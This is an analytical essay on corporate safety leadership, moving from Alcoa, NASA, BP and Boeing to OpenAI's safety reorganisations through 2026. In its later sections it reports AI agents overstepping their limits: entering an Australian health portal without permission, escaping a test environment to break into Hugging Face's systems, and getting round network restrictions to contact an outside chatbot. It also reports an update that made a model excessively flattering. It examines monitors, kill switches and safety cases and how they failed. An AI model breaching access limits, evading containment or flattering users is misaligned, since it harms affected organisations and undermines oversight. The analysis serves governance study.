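Paul O'Neill, who became chief executive of the American aluminium company Alcoa in 1987, is the standard example of a new leader who did change how people worked. He told surprised investors that worker safety would be his first priority. Workers regularly died in Alcoa's plants, but no single disaster had preceded his appointment. A few months after he arrived, a young man was killed trying to repair a machine in Arizona. O'Neill told his executives that they had caused the death and that it was his own failure of leadership.

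O'Neill could act on his own authority. According to Charles Duhigg's *The Power of Habit* (2012), O'Neill required the head of each business unit to report any injury to him within 24 hours, with a plan to prevent another. To meet that deadline, unit heads needed to hear quickly from their managers, who in turn needed to hear from the shop floor. O'Neill linked promotion to compliance and told managers not to wait for a budget before fixing a hazard.

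In 1996, a shareholder complained that fumes had made workers ill at an Alcoa plant in Mexico. O'Neill sent people to investigate, found that a senior executive had known about the problem and not reported it to headquarters, and dismissed him. O'Neill was using nearly all of Edgar Schein's primary mechanisms for embedding culture at once, from what he measured to whom he dismissed.

Alcoa's rate of injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day fell nearly 90%, from 1.86 per 100 workers in 1987 to about 0.2 when O'Neill retired as chairman at the end of 2000. Regression to the mean can't easily explain the drop, because Alcoa's rate was already well below the American average when he started and kept falling for more than a decade. Injury rates also fell across American industry in the 1990s, but by much less.

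The exact size of the improvement is open to doubt. A company can reduce lost workdays without preventing injuries by giving injured workers desk jobs the next morning. Managers who fear for their careers may also discourage reports, and in the Mexican case at least one serious problem was still hidden nine years into O'Neill's tenure. Newer machinery and buying or selling plants could also have changed the rate. Most importantly, BP misjudged the risk of explosions by relying on this kind of measure.

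### Comparing the cases

The table separates the two rounds of reform at NASA and BP, because the powers that came with them were so different.

| Organisation | Leader or post | Powers and money | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, 1986 | New head of safety | Policy and advice; programmes still funded most safety staff | Columbia accident with similar organisational causes |
| NASA, 2003–06 | Same head of safety | Technical authority outside the programmes | Open dissent in 2006; silenced staff on Starliner |
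| BP, 2005–07 | New safety function, then a new chief executive | Standards and audits; $1 billion for Texas City | Record proposed fine; Deepwater Horizon |
| BP, 2010 | Same head of safety, new chief executive | Power to intervene; bonuses tied to safety | Fewer serious leaks, in a smaller company |
| Boeing, 2021 | New chief aerospace safety officer | Senior rank; no published power to stop work | Gap between managers and staff; door panel accident |
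| Alcoa, 1987 | New chief executive | Control of promotion, spending and dismissal | Far fewer recorded injuries |

O'Connor at NASA and Bly at BP are the most informative cases in the table because each kept his job while his powers grew. Practice seems to have improved around both men, which fits the view that authority and money matter more than who holds the post. But fear after the accidents may also have made staff more careful. Experience at NASA suggests that such care fades, whereas a rule about who pays the safety staff lasts until someone changes it.

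These cases also make safety posts look less effective than they probably are. People write about NASA, BP and Boeing because they failed again. A company that appointed a good safety chief after an accident and then went 30 years without another would not attract this kind of investigation, and nobody knows how many such companies there are.

Of these people, Rodney and Delaney most resemble a head of safety at OpenAI. The Columbia board would probably have objected to Jared Kaplan's double role in research and safety at Anthropic. It criticised NASA for letting one safety manager at the Johnson Space Center fill several overlapping roles, so that he gave supposedly independent assessments of his own work.

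## What followed the changes of safety leadership at OpenAI from 2023 to June 2026?

Outsiders studying the changes in OpenAI's safety leadership have to rely on resignation posts, leaks to reporters, the company's own statements and, since the spring of 2026, sworn testimony from a lawsuit. No accident board has gone through OpenAI's emails as investigators went through NASA's. Outsiders can still date most of the changes and sometimes see what happened next.

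The table covers five teams. Superalignment worked on future superintelligent models, Preparedness on catastrophic risks and Safety Systems on current models. AGI Readiness studied whether OpenAI and society were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work. Mission Alignment mainly explained the company's mission to staff and the public.

| Team | Leader | What happened | Type of change |
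|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, from July 2023 | Both resigned in May 2024 and the team ended | Abolition |
| Preparedness | Aleksander Madry, from October 2023 | Moved to other research in July 2024 | Succession |
| Preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, from July 2024 (at first with Lilian Weng) | Moved to other work by April 2025 | Succession after a long vacancy |
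| Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro, from February 2026 | Still in post in June 2026 | None |
| AGI Readiness | Miles Brundage | Resigned in October 2024 and the team ended | Abolition |
| Safety Systems | Lilian Weng, from 2023 | Left in November 2024 | Succession |
| Safety Systems | Johannes Heidecke, from 2024 | Still in post in June 2026 | None |
| Mission Alignment | Joshua Achiam, from September 2024 | Team ended in February 2026; Achiam became "chief futurist" | Abolition |

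Gizmodo took Mission Alignment for the successor to Superalignment, but closing it probably cost OpenAI little research or testing.

OpenAI and the press described Madry's move differently. Sam Altman said that Madry was starting a very important research project, according to Reuters (2024). Verdict reported that Altman also called the handover part of "unifying our safety work". NBC Connecticut's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* called the move a removal. According to Rogelberg's *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (2025), Madry's new job concerned AI reasoning, with safety as a related part. After Quiñonero Candela moved on too, OpenAI left Madry's old post empty for around ten months, slightly longer than Silicon Valley Bank went without a chief risk officer.

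### The board dismisses the chief executive

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Ilya Sutskever, a director and co-leader of Superalignment, voted for the dismissal, as did Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave. Many of them were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, which Altman's removal put at risk. Altman returned within five days, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board.

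Much of the detail comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early funder who accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Sutskever testified in May 2026 that he had spent months gathering evidence before the dismissal, according to *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). McCauley listed the board's concerns as resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior executives had raised, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

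Mira Murati testified that while she was chief technology officer, Altman falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). If Murati is right, OpenAI had a formal safety check on releases and its chief executive tried to bypass it.

OpenAI's account is different. A law firm that investigated the dismissal for the company reported in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust led to the dismissal, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Miller (2026) reported in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* that Achiam was among the trial witnesses who disputed that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments. The jury rejected Musk's case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but a verdict on his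 legal claims doesn't settle whether each witness was right.

The board had a clear formal right to choose the chief executive but could not enforce its choice. The staff had no vote, but they could leave together, and the company was worth little without them. A safety leader at OpenAI who later considered taking a dispute to the board would have known how the last dispute ended. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the AGI Readiness team, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

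In May 2024, Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself (Fortune, 2024). Their experience also counts against relying on one trusted person inside a company for safety. McCauley testified that OpenAI's nonprofit structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that the board had come to doubt what Altman was telling it. A board that relies on an honest head of safety for its information has much the same weakness, and the chief executive can usually replace that person. Outside rules also need trustworthy people, since inspectors depend partly on what staff tell them, but the rules stay in force when one person leaves.

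### The 20% pledge

When OpenAI announced Superalignment in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported that the team never got anything close, according to half a dozen people familiar with it. The team received much less in the company's quarterly budgets, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

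The promise was also vague. One source said that nobody ever told the team how to count the 20%. Spread evenly over four years, it would have meant 5% of the 2023 stock each year, or about 4% in total by the time the team ended ten months later. But OpenAI could equally have provided 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year, in which case it had not yet broken the pledge when it closed the team. The pledge also covered only chips the company had already secured, so it would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI acquired more. Sutskever and Leike apparently had neither a schedule nor a definition that they could use to hold the company to its word.

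Five of Kahn's sources said access to chips got worse after November 2023. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, and the sources said he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. This is the best evidence in OpenAI's record that a particular leader affected resources.

This evidence is ambiguous, though, because the team lost Sutskever, its strongest advocate, just after he had helped to dismiss the chief executive. Its requests might have failed even if he had come back to make them. Another source told Kahn that the team had been short of the promised resources from the start, when Sutskever still had all of his influence. If so, even a co-founder who was both chief scientist and a director could not get them.

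After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman replied that safety work had to "match the stakes of each new model". They wanted close testing of models under development and put less emphasis on theoretical work about how to control future ones. This suggests that they disagreed with Leike about which safety research should get chips, as well as how many. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said what happened to the remaining three years of the pledge.

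The company moved the team's roughly 25 members into other research groups. Holmes wrote in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that this might help, while agreeing that critics had good reason to be sceptical. But the researchers now had to compete for chips inside groups with other goals, and outsiders could no longer check how much computing power went to long-term safety.

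### A board committee and a revised framework

Less than two weeks after Superalignment ended, OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee. Altman was at first one of its leaders (Morris, 2024). OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved, and the Associated Press (2025) described this as the authority to halt a release.

Soon after two safety leaders left, the board gained more power on paper to stop a launch, but the safety function did not. The resignations may have contributed to this change, since they drew a great deal of criticism. The record of the board's safety committee is hard to judge because its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say in late 2025 whether it had ever held back a model, citing confidentiality.

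OpenAI also revised its Preparedness Framework. It published the first version in December 2023, under Madry, and the second in April 2025. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, summarises the older rules.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
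| Levels | Low, medium, high and critical | High and Critical |
| Release | Allowed if the model scores medium or below after safeguards | Allowed at High if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| Further development | Allowed if the model scores high or below after safeguards | At Critical, requires safeguards during development |
| Weaker rules if a competitor takes more risk | No provision | Allowed on certain conditions |

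The 2025 release rules differ less from the 2023 rules than they appear to. The 2023 rules also allowed OpenAI to release a very capable model if safeguards brought its risk score down to medium. The 2025 rules dropped that score, and the Safety Advisory Group instead judges whether the safeguards are good enough. A strict group could block as many launches as before, but outsiders no longer have a simple test for holding the company to its rules. The exception for competitors more clearly loosens the rules. OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as a catastrophic risk under the framework and left it to its usage policies and other rules.

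A new head of Preparedness doesn't deserve the credit or blame for all this. OpenAI was already working on the revision in February 2025, and Quiñonero Candela had moved to other work by the time the company published it. Whoever ran Preparedness could draft changes but needed Altman's approval.

The framework also kept operating while OpenAI had no head of Preparedness. In July 2025, about five months before it advertised for a new head, OpenAI decided to treat its ChatGPT agent as High for biological risk and activated the safeguards that this level requires. Staff, rules and an advisory group evidently kept the process going, although a good head might have noticed problems that they missed.

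### Testing time and system cards

OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch, according to sources cited in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024). OpenAI said it had spent six months on safety work for GPT-4 a year earlier. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had invited staff to a launch party for GPT-4o before testing began. A spokesperson told the newspaper that OpenAI had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

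GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024, two days before Leike announced his resignation. Leike still co-led Superalignment and Madry still ran Preparedness at the time, so neither man's departure can have caused the rush to release it. The rush looks more like one of the reasons Leike left.

Testing periods remained short under later leaders. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine new models. Heidecke, by then head of Safety Systems, told the newspaper that OpenAI had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The company pointed to its automated tests. Automation may explain why testing took less time, but it does not explain setting a launch date before the results were in.

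OpenAI's practice of publishing system cards did not clearly change after any of the leadership changes. It published GPT-4o's card in August 2024, about three months after the launch. The card for o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, came out with the full model in December 2024, a few weeks after Weng left. In February 2025, OpenAI released its deep research tool to some paying customers first and promised to publish a card before expanding access. Two months later it released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying the model was not at the frontier. Whether and when OpenAI published a card seems to have depended on the product and the company's definition of a frontier model.

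Heidecke's succession to Weng is the closest to a like-for-like replacement in this period. He had joined OpenAI in 2021, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), so he already knew the company. Outsiders could see little change when he took over. This is consistent with the view that structure matters most, but also with OpenAI having chosen someone who would carry on as before.

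A clearer change in launch rules followed an incident in April 2025, and Heidecke led Safety Systems throughout. An update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Some expert testers had thought its behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because automated tests looked fine and users in a trial liked it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and promised to treat such problems as reasons to block future launches.

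### Who left

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, estimated in August 2024 that about 30 OpenAI staff had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) names eight of those who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. Leike and Schulman both joined Anthropic. In reply, OpenAI's spokesperson neither confirmed nor corrected the numbers, but said the company was "proud of our track record" on safety.

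Kokotajlo's estimate is limited because he had left in April and was relying on what he knew of former colleagues. It also leaves out the people who worked on the safety of existing products, and some of those he counted as remaining had moved to teams where they could continue similar work. Some prominent AI researchers, such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, considered the danger from AGI overhyped and would not have thought OpenAI much less safe without these staff. Even so, any new leader would struggle to replace nearly half of a small specialist group lost within months, because so few people had that experience.

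Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up", with no coordinated walkout. He also said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish, which had a "chilling effect" on work about risk. Brundage made a similar complaint about publishing when he resigned two months later. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial.

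According to Meyer, OpenAI offered Brundage funding, computing credits and early access to models for his work outside the company, where its spokesperson said he could have a wider impact. Both sides were polite, but OpenAI still split up his team and moved its economists under a new chief economist. Campbell testified that when her team was abolished, she was offered the chance to find another job at OpenAI but saw no opening for the work she wanted to do, so she left too.

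### Which came first?

Leike said in his resignation posts that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "for quite some time", according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. He also wrote that safety culture had taken "a backseat to shiny products" over the previous years. If he was right, safety had already lost priority before he left, and his departure was a result of that.

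Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Kokotajlo's worries about the culture began before November 2023, though he thought the board crisis "sealed the deal". One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips began in Superalignment's first months, and the hurried tests of GPT-4o came before the resignations. Brundage's job had also been shrinking for some time. Meyer reports that OpenAI had taken current policy questions away from him as it hired more senior people, which is known in Silicon Valley as "getting layered".

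People who resign have a reason to describe a long decline, since it makes their decision look considered, and Leike was about to join a competitor. But he and Kokotajlo had given up influence over a technology they thought was dangerous, and Kokotajlo had also risked losing a fortune in equity. The dates of the chip refusals and of GPT-4o's launch don't depend on how anyone felt about the company.

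A departure can still make an existing trend worse. When Leike left, OpenAI closed his team within days, and several of its researchers resigned over the following months. Each exit removed someone who might have objected to the next hurried launch. Fortune (2024) reported in May that new recruits often came from product, sales and marketing. Such hiring would have changed what most of OpenAI's staff considered normal, even if every safety leader had stayed.

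Campbell saw the same shift from research towards products during her years at the company. She thought OpenAI could hardly achieve its mission without the work her team had done. Leike was more hopeful, at least in public. In his last posts, he told OpenAI's employees that they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed (Goldman, 2024). He had no control over chips, launch dates or promotions himself, and he didn't say how employees could change the culture without it.

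## What changed at OpenAI after its safety chief left in July 2026?

Johannes Heidecke told colleagues in the week of 6 July 2026 that he was leaving OpenAI after two years as head of safety systems. Over the next five months, OpenAI paused training twice, held back a model and built a central switch for stopping research jobs. It also dismissed three safety researchers, and David Robinson resigned, calling the company's culture broken. Some of the trouble began while Heidecke was still in charge.

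### The order of events

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 May | OpenAI publishes its Frontier Governance Framework |
| 18 June | An OpenAI agent enters an Australian health services portal without permission, and OpenAI doesn't notice |
| Week of 6 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6; news emerges that safety teams will report to Mia Glaese and that Heidecke is leaving |
| July | OpenAI agents escape a test environment and break into Hugging Face's systems |
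| End of July | Heidecke is due to leave; OpenAI reportedly disbands the Preparedness team, which it denies |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that its Astra model may have Critical cyber capabilities |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause and stricter monitoring |
| 20 September | A research model reaches an outside chatbot, and a second pause follows |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes guidelines for safety cases in training |
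| 1 October | Training resumes, with no live internet access |
| 9 November | OpenAI announces Control Room, its system for stopping research jobs |
| Mid-November | OpenAI announces agreements with four embedded assessors |
| 18 November | OpenAI describes holding back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards |

By early December, Robinson and the three researchers had gone, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had joined OpenAI's board.

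The July reorganisation was probably not a response to the Hugging Face attack. Wired's Maxwell Zeff did not mention the attack when he broke the news on 10 July, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had given staff a different reason in a memo. He wrote that "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and that much shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate. Zeff also reported that OpenAI had said GPT-5.6, released that week, showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models.

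The June intrusion took longer to come to light. An agent looking up public spending on medicines got into the Australian portal and opened some private files, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. Australian officials said it had not reached anyone's personal data. OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August while reviewing its models' past activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September. Heidecke still ran safety systems when the agent got in, so his departure can't have caused the intrusion, but his successors were in charge during the month OpenAI took to tell Australia.

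OpenAI lost other experienced safety staff that summer, including Sandhini Agarwal, who also left in July, according to Axios. Agarwal was chairing the Safety Advisory Group in the spring of 2025, when OpenAI had just put all its safety governance under that group, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Somebody else may have taken over as chair by 2026. Even so, OpenAI faced its hardest safety decisions that August without two people who had helped run the process the year before.

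### Integration or independence?

After the reorganisation, Saachi Jain reported to Glaese, who reported to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* in the newsletter aidatumpoint. If Jain's testers want to delay a launch and Glaese disagrees, the next person up the line is Chen, the executive responsible for producing the models.

Chen argues that safety staff who work alongside researchers can influence a model before anyone has promised a launch date. The Hugging Face attack is a decent example, though it probably wasn't his reason. The agents involved were taking part in an internal cybersecurity evaluation with reduced safeguards, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The evaluation was itself safety work, but it depended on research infrastructure shared with other teams, and weaknesses in that infrastructure let the agents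 out. People who design dangerous tests need to talk constantly to the people who maintain the computers, which is easier inside one department.

Critics argue that a safety team inside the research department has less power to block a launch. According to The Next Web, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. The July change may therefore have been smaller than it looks from the new titles.

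Both sides can find support in the three lines of defence model, which banks and many other companies use to divide responsibility for risk. Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, described how AI developers could apply it in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023).

| Line | Job | Who might do it at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| First | Runs the activities that create risk and manages that risk every day | Research and product teams |
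| Second | Sets standards, advises the first line and challenges its decisions | Safety, security and compliance specialists |
| Third | Checks independently whether the first two lines work, and reports to the board | Internal auditors, perhaps with outside help |

Schuett thought the model could help companies find risks nobody was covering, manage risks more effectively and give boards a better basis for overseeing executives.

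A supporter of Chen would emphasise the first line. They would argue that researchers see a training run before anyone else, so safety experts can prevent more mistakes by working with them than by reviewing the finished model. A critic would say that Jain's teams belong in the second line, and that people can't easily challenge an executive who influences their promotions and computing budget.

These arguments are compatible if OpenAI has a second line elsewhere. The Safety Advisory Group is the obvious candidate because it can recommend against a launch regardless of who Jain reports to. But its members are company leaders, and the chief executive can reject their advice. NASA's technical authorities were in a stronger position after the Columbia accident because their funding came from outside the programmes they checked. Research on banks offers some support for giving a risk officer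 direct access to the board, though it covers very few officers.

Having three lines of defence on paper guarantees little. Many banks used the model before the 2008 financial crisis, and the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that it had given them a misplaced sense of security. The Hugging Face attack also complicates the usual division of jobs, because safety staff create a risk themselves when they run a dangerous evaluation. For that activity they are the first line, and somebody else should check them.

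The dispute over the Preparedness team is also partly about structure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, worried that with separate leaders for biological and cyber risk, no single team now has a full view of the risks. Jain, to whom those leaders report, could presumably form that view, but would have to do so while overseeing the rest of safety. The arrangement would be hardest to manage for a model whose hacking skills made its knowledge of biology more dangerous, because each leader would be responsible for only half of the problem.

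### The August rules and the September alert

OpenAI's first pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The company stopped this training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Sam Altman described the pause as keeping a promise to step in when models' capabilities outran the company's ability to make them safe, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*.

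At the same time, OpenAI announced its rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't clear a critical alert within 30 minutes. The rule covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, one of the company's newer models.

A month later, on Sunday 20 September, a research model that should have been working offline got around its network restrictions. It contacted an outside chatbot and asked for help with its task, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff shut it down by hand about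 two and a half hours after the alert.

That is roughly five times as long as the August rule allowed. The rule applied only to critical boundaries, but the boundary between an experimental model and the internet seems clearly critical.

OpenAI said the missing automatic stop had led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Staff may have assumed that a serious breach would have triggered the automatic stop. Bank traders may similarly have relaxed when they believed a risk officer was watching. There is no sign that a manager wanted to keep the run going, so the delay looks more like poor preparation than commercial pressure. The rule was only a month old, and weekend staffing may have added to the delay.

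The quick alert makes the monitoring system look better than it was. Mediafax reports that OpenAI later found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and that the system had underrated the severity of some of them. In some cases, an agent's failure to find the information it was looking for had counted as a sign that it hadn't got out.

After the run ended, OpenAI decided never to resume training that model. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and attacked its own defences again. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI's upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

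### Safety cases

The September run had a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Google DeepMind requires before some releases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats such an argument as holding only "in a given context". For example, an argument that a model is safe offline doesn't establish that it is safe with an internet connection.

OpenAI's case relied on two assumptions, according to its statement in NDTV Profit:

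1. The model could not reach the live internet.
2. If it did manage to, monitoring would detect it.

The first assumption was wrong. The second held on 20 September, but the other cases OpenAI found suggest it wasn't reliable. Because monitoring alone can't contain a model, the argument also needed a third assumption, that somebody would stop the run soon after an alert. Stopping the run after the alert took two and a half hours.

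Safety cases are still useful despite this failure. Because OpenAI had written down its assumptions, it could identify which one had failed and decide that other runs relying on it should also stop. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which Schuett co-wrote, starts from the similar idea that a developer should be able to explain why it thinks a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Putting that explanation in writing lets other people challenge it.

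Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should be required to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

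By November OpenAI had made an approved safety case compulsory for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). If project heads can approve their own projects' safety cases, the requirement may become a formality. An approver from outside the project would have a veto over research, which OpenAI's safety function never had under the 2025 Preparedness Framework.

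### Control Room

Control Room is OpenAI's attempt to fix the step that failed in September. Each research job gets an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. A researcher or a monitoring system can withdraw that permission, and within 35 seconds the job can get no further output. There is a delay because the software briefly stores recent permissions to handle the number of requests.

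The stop order doesn't depend on the researchers' own code, which can keep running but can't do much without the model. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests. The Insider reported in November that this system already covered frontier research and would soon cover the rest.

The 35 seconds are measured from when a person or system decides to stop the job, so they aren't directly comparable with September's two and a half hours, most of which seems to have passed before that decision. Control Room would have helped a great deal if the monitoring system had sent the stop order itself, but much less if a confused person still had to decide.

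OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room or how many of those stops were false alarms, according to CIOL. If false alarms keep interrupting expensive runs, researchers will ask for a less sensitive monitor. OpenAI's response would reveal a lot about its priorities, and a new head of safety could influence that response considerably without any change in the written rules.

### Assessors and a new director

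In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study or test AI models. Each works inside OpenAI within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask to delay publication.

The assessors could do some of the third line's work, since they don't depend on Chen or Glaese for promotion. Their main limitation is probably the agreed scope, because an assessor who studies whether monitoring catches misbehaving models may never see how managers react to an inconvenient result. The assessors also can't order OpenAI to do anything, so their influence depends on whether directors, customers or regulators read their reports.

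Paul Christiano's appointment may give the board someone who can follow the technical evidence. Christiano led alignment work on language models at OpenAI until 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. His appointment partly answers Rosie Campbell's complaint that the directors appointed after the 2023 crisis lacked their predecessors' safety experience. He also has a vote on whether to keep the chief executive, which no head of safety has had since Ilya Sutskever. But the other directors can easily outvote him, and the staff revolt that brought Altman back in 2023 showed how hard it is for the board to remove a chief executive.

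### The dismissals and Robinson's resignation

Karl Koch sees the dismissals as a warning against letting AI companies police themselves. The case for this view is that safety researchers are the people most likely to discover something that embarrasses the company, and their colleagues will notice if those who speak up lose their jobs.

An employer in this position could argue that safety researchers also handle secrets. They may know how to bypass a model's safeguards, or know about weaknesses in other companies' systems, so a developer that never punished leaks would also be dangerous. Three dismissals are also too few to establish a pattern in a company of thousands.

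The important facts are whether the three had first raised their concerns internally, what happened to those concerns, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed a product engineer for the same conduct. A court could test the last question under California's whistleblower law, which can require the company to prove that it would have dismissed a covered employee anyway. Even if OpenAI won such a case, the dismissals could still discourage other staff from speaking up, because few would want to risk years of unvested equity to find out what conduct could get them dismissed.

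Robinson left by choice. His complaint about constant sprints and iterative deployment was much broader. Part of his complaint is hard to dispute, because Chen had told staff in July that training was speeding up and release cycles were getting shorter. The disagreement is over whether OpenAI's safeguards could keep up.

OpenAI's strongest defense is its record since August. The company wrote in November that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases", and cited the pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra as examples. It kept its largest planned training run on hold, which a company that cared only about speed wouldn't have done.

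But most of these examples also fit Robinson's description. OpenAI tightened its research environment after agents broke out of it. After an automatic stop failed, it built a reliable way to stop jobs. These improvements are real, but OpenAI made them through the method he criticised, and they don't address his fear of a failure too severe to learn from.

The best evidence against Robinson comes from decisions based on tests rather than accidents. OpenAI restricted Astra in August because it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities, before Astra was known to have harmed anyone. GPT-6.1 Astra may be another case. OpenAI wrote that it held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. By December the company had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, so it gave up only one release. Both decisions came within months of the Hugging Face attack, when caution was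 easiest to defend, so they are weaker evidence than a similar decision after two years without a serious incident would be.

### Incentives, decision rights and practices

The changes since July are mostly to decision rights and practices.

| Type | What changed | Evidence from use |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | More computing power for monitoring; priority for safety work in secured environments | OpenAI accepted the costs in August, but in December made revenue its most important measure |
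| Decision rights | A 30-minute limit for clearing alerts; safety reviews between stages; approved safety cases; Control Room | Staff missed the 30-minute limit in September; OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Practices | Training without live internet access; monitoring of all frontier reinforcement learning; published reports on misaligned models | Monitoring flagged September's breach in 15 minutes, but underrated some others |

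Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI moved resources towards safety in August. According to Help Net Security, the company estimated that its expanded monitoring added 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It also moved safety and alignment work into the new secured environments first, while many other jobs stayed paused. Superalignment's leaders had asked for extra chips between quarterly budgets and were usually refused. Computing power for monitoring is harder to refuse because it is built into every monitored job, but it is used to watch current models, not to research future ones.

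These changes were to resources, and there is no sign that pay or promotion changed in the same direction. Some signals were discouraging. In August, one of Axios' sources described the summer's departures as the long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. The source may have meant the commercial executives, but Axios' list of departures also included the heads of safety and ethics, so a safety researcher who read it could reasonably wonder what counted as good performance.

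The safety reviews between stages may be the most important new decision right. The older framework concentrated on release. A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. A safety leader who can influence those reviews gets involved earlier, as Chen promised. However, the September run was still in the research stage, and all the failures that day came before any such review.

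The clearest change in practice may be that OpenAI is more open about its own failures. Its *Safety Systems* page lists a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, with six initial reports, and a post on how the company will do better for Australia. According to Mediafax, OpenAI also notified dozens of outside organisations that its agents had got past their security controls or affected their systems in other unwanted ways, and began a review expected to last months. OpenAI chose what to publish, but it could have said much less about the two and a half hours in September.

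OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring in place, and the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This published result deserves less weight because the engineers already knew what kind of attack to look for. The September breach was a fairer test because nobody had prepared the system for it.

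### Weighing the causes

Glaese and Jain took up their new roles before nearly all of these changes, so the dates alone can't rule them out as a cause. They may have argued for the pauses, and putting safety under research may have helped them get research infrastructure rebuilt quickly. But the public record shows no decision that either of them clearly made, and Altman announced the August pause himself.

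The Hugging Face attack explains more of the changes than the new leadership does. OpenAI dates its stronger safeguards from that incident, and the details support its account, though a company has reasons to present itself as quick to learn. After agents escaped from a research environment, the company isolated those environments. After a run failed to stop in September, it had a system for stopping runs by November. New leaders with their own plans would probably have made some reforms that didn't match the latest failure so closely.

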